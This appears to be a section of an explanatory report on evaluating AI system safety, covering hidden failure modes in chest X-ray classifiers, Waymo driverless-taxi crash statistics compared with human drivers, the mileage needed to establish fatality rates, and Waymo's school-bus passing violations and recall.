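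Each method can miss groups of images that cause errors. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that splitting results by recorded attributes such as age or sex can't reveal errors caused by unrecorded image properties. Clustering usually relies on a network's internal description of each image, but training leads the network to ignore details that seem irrelevant. If one scanner's images cause errors, clustering may not separate them from other scanners' images.

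Small groups also give uncertain results. If a test set contains only 20 partly solid tumours and the network finds 15, the true detection rate could be from about 51 to 91 per cent. A hospital would need to test the network on many more such tumours to know whether there was a problem.

Once developers know the groups, they can train for them. The standard method, according to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), is GroupDRO, which minimises the worst group's average loss instead of the overall average. JTT and DFR need fewer group labels because JTT concentrates on difficult examples and DFR retrains only the network's last layer. One mislabelled scan has little effect on a group's average, so these methods avoid the main danger of minimising the largest single loss. They don't solve the problem of finding the groups, which *Beyond Metadata* tries to address.

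### Crash rates of driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has published far more mileage data than other operators of driverless taxis. The table compares Waymo's own analysis with an independent one from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the US car insurers' research institute. Negative percentages mean that Waymo's cars had fewer crashes per mile than human drivers.

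| | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2021 to 2024 | Up to June 2026 |
| Driverless miles | About 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Crashes a person would normally report to the police | −68% | – |
| Crashes with any injury | −81% | −82% |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | – | −95% |
| San Francisco | −35%, reportable crashes | −90%, injury crashes |
| Austin | +4%, reportable crashes | −84%, injury crashes |

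IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how researchers adjusted for differences in crash reporting. Companies had to report even minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers removed duplicates and other unsuitable records, then judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of the remaining 736 crashes, which came from several companies, 22 per cent met that standard, including 64 with driverless Waymos. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

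Waymo compares its cars with passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report. If that means dividing the reported rate by 0.68, the human rate was 2.56 injury crashes per million miles before the correction and 3.77 after it. Waymo's rate was 0.67, which would still be about 74 per cent below the uncorrected human rate.

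The larger disagreement between the Waymo and IIHS analyses is over individual cities. Waymo's adjusted rate for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, which is higher than the IIHS rate for all reportable crashes across four cities. Waymo weights its figure by location and adjusts for unreported injuries, both of which raise it. The IIHS study also covers an earlier period, and its Austin sample was small. The two analyses agree well enough to support the finding of a large overall reduction in injuries, but the percentage for a single city depends heavily on the method.

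The reduction also varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404, a reduction of 96 per cent. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169, a reduction of 48 per cent. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the 88 can include crashes in which a human driver hit a Waymo taxi from behind.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the criticism that comparing new cars full of sensors with all human drivers, including those in old cars, may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. It also reports an argument by Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, that overall figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents. The article cites federal records of 797 crashes in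 six months, but these include any physical contact. Waymo estimates that 41 per cent of its reported collisions changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour.

### How many miles a fatality rate requires

Deaths are the most serious outcome, and their rate is the hardest to measure because they are so rare. Kalra and Paddock estimated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. They used the rule of three, which gives the required distance as three divided by the death rate.

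Waymo reported 220.6 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026 and 271.3 million by the end of June, an increase of 50.7 million in three months. At that pace, the total would have passed 322 million by the end of September.

Reaching that distance isn't enough by itself, because the estimate assumes that nobody has died. The Waymo figures above combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't show whether anyone died. Treating deaths as independent events gives the distances required if there have been one or more deaths.

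| What the record must show, with 95 per cent confidence | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| Fatality rate no higher than the US average, after no deaths | 275 million |
| The same, after one death | 435 million |
| The same, after three deaths | 711 million |
| The fleet's own rate to within 20 per cent, if it equals the US average | 8.8 billion |

The last figure follows from the relative uncertainty in a count of $n$ deaths, which is about $1.96/\sqrt{n}$. Reducing this to 0.2 requires about 96 deaths, which would occur over 8.8 billion miles at the average rate. Waymo would need about 43 years to reach that mileage at its spring 2026 pace.

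A safe fleet of self-driving cars can easily fail a test that requires zero deaths. If its true fatality rate were one-fifth of the US average, it would still have a 45 per cent chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. A single death soon after that distance would therefore be weak evidence about whether the cars were safer than human drivers.

The US average is also an imperfect standard because it covers every kind of road, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets in five areas. Waymo advises against using national averages. The 271.3 million miles also span several years of software updates, which the rule of three doesn't account for.

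The evidence on serious injuries is clearer over the same mileage. Waymo's percentages imply that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance, while Waymo had about three. Allowing for random variation in Waymo's count, but not for uncertainty in the human rate, the reduction would be roughly 85 to 99 per cent. If deaths fall along with serious injuries, this is good evidence that the fleet prevents deaths too. But a network can fail in ways that people rarely do, and a higher proportion of the resulting serious crashes could be fatal.

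### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must normally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta did not stay stopped for such a bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation in October.

The school district in Austin then reported 19 similar cases. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's lawyer as saying that five of them came after Waymo's letter of 5 November, which had reassured the district about software updates. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo identified a software fault that could make a taxi slow down or stop for a bus and then drive on. It updated the software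 on 17 November and said it believed the taxis now handled these situations better than human drivers. In December it issued a formal recall, which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) says covered 3,067 vehicles.

A district spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that the violations continued after the recall. By 23 January 2026, when the NTSB opened its own investigation, cameras on the district's buses had recorded 23 cases.

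Waymo's crash rates for Austin show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and no serious ones. Illegally passing a bus usually doesn't cause a crash, so these rates miss most such violations. The fleet can therefore be much safer than human drivers on average and still repeat a dangerous mistake in one situation.

The district's count doesn't give a failure rate, though, because that requires the number of times a taxi met a stopped bus. The 23 violations would be a failure rate of 1 per cent if there were 2,300 encounters, but 10 per cent if there were 230. Testing Waymo's claim to do better than people requires the failure rates of both its taxis and human drivers. To show that an update had reduced the taxis' rate below one in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 consecutive encounters without a violation, by the rule of three.

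The records also don't show that a neural network caused the violations. A car that stops and then continues may have recognised the bus correctly but followed a bad rule about when to move off. The NTSB lists the cause of another incident, on 12 January, as under investigation. According to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, six vehicles, including a human-driven one, passed the bus in that incident.

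### Comparing the system with people

The last incident supports a common reply to evidence of rare failures, that people also fail in rare cases. Drivers get tired, drunk or distracted, and doctors often recognise sepsis hours after the first signs. If people would do worse in the same situations, removing an imperfect system could cause more harm than keeping it.

This reply is strong when the choice is between the system and the people it would replace. Waymo compares its taxis with all human drivers in the same areas to measure the taxis' effect on current traffic. It has also tested its software against a model of an unimpaired driver who always watches the hazard, a much higher standard. The most relevant comparison for a taxi service might be other taxi drivers, but Waymo says no public source has suitable data on their crashes and mileage.

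In a hospital, the alert advises the doctor, so it should be judged by whether patients do better when doctors have it than when they don't. Comparing the model's accuracy with the doctor's is of limited use. An alert that finds some cases early could still do harm overall if doctors learn to ignore it after thousands of false alarms. A hospital could measure the alert's effect by introducing it on randomly chosen wards first and comparing deaths, delays in treatment and unnecessary antibiotics between wards with and without it.

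For either kind of system, a safety decision needs the expected harm under each available option:

$$H = \sum_s n_s\, p_s\, c_s$$

Here $n_s$ is how often situation $s$ occurs, $p_s$ is how often the system or person fails in it, and $c_s$ is the average harm from a failure. An overall crash rate combines all the situations, so it can be useful for deciding whether to run a taxi service at all. It is much less useful for deciding whether the taxis' operational design domain should include the school run.

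School districts in Atlanta and Austin asked Waymo to stop driving during those hours. In Austin, Waymo drove about 5.3 million miles from April to June 2026, with 2.73 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would have had. If a pause had shifted a tenth of those miles to human drivers, there would have been about 1.4 more injury crashes in those three months, by Waymo's figures.

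The district documented 23 violations in roughly the first five months of the school year, a rate of about 14 every three months. If a pause prevented all 14, it would reduce total injuries only if more than about one violation in ten would otherwise have hurt someone. If hitting a child counts as ten times as harmful as an average injury crash, that threshold drops to one in 100. The estimate is rough because the fleet grew between the two periods and human drivers pass buses too. A working software fix would prevent the violations without losing the other safety benefits, so the fact that Waymo is safer than the average driver doesn't justify leaving the fault unrepaired.
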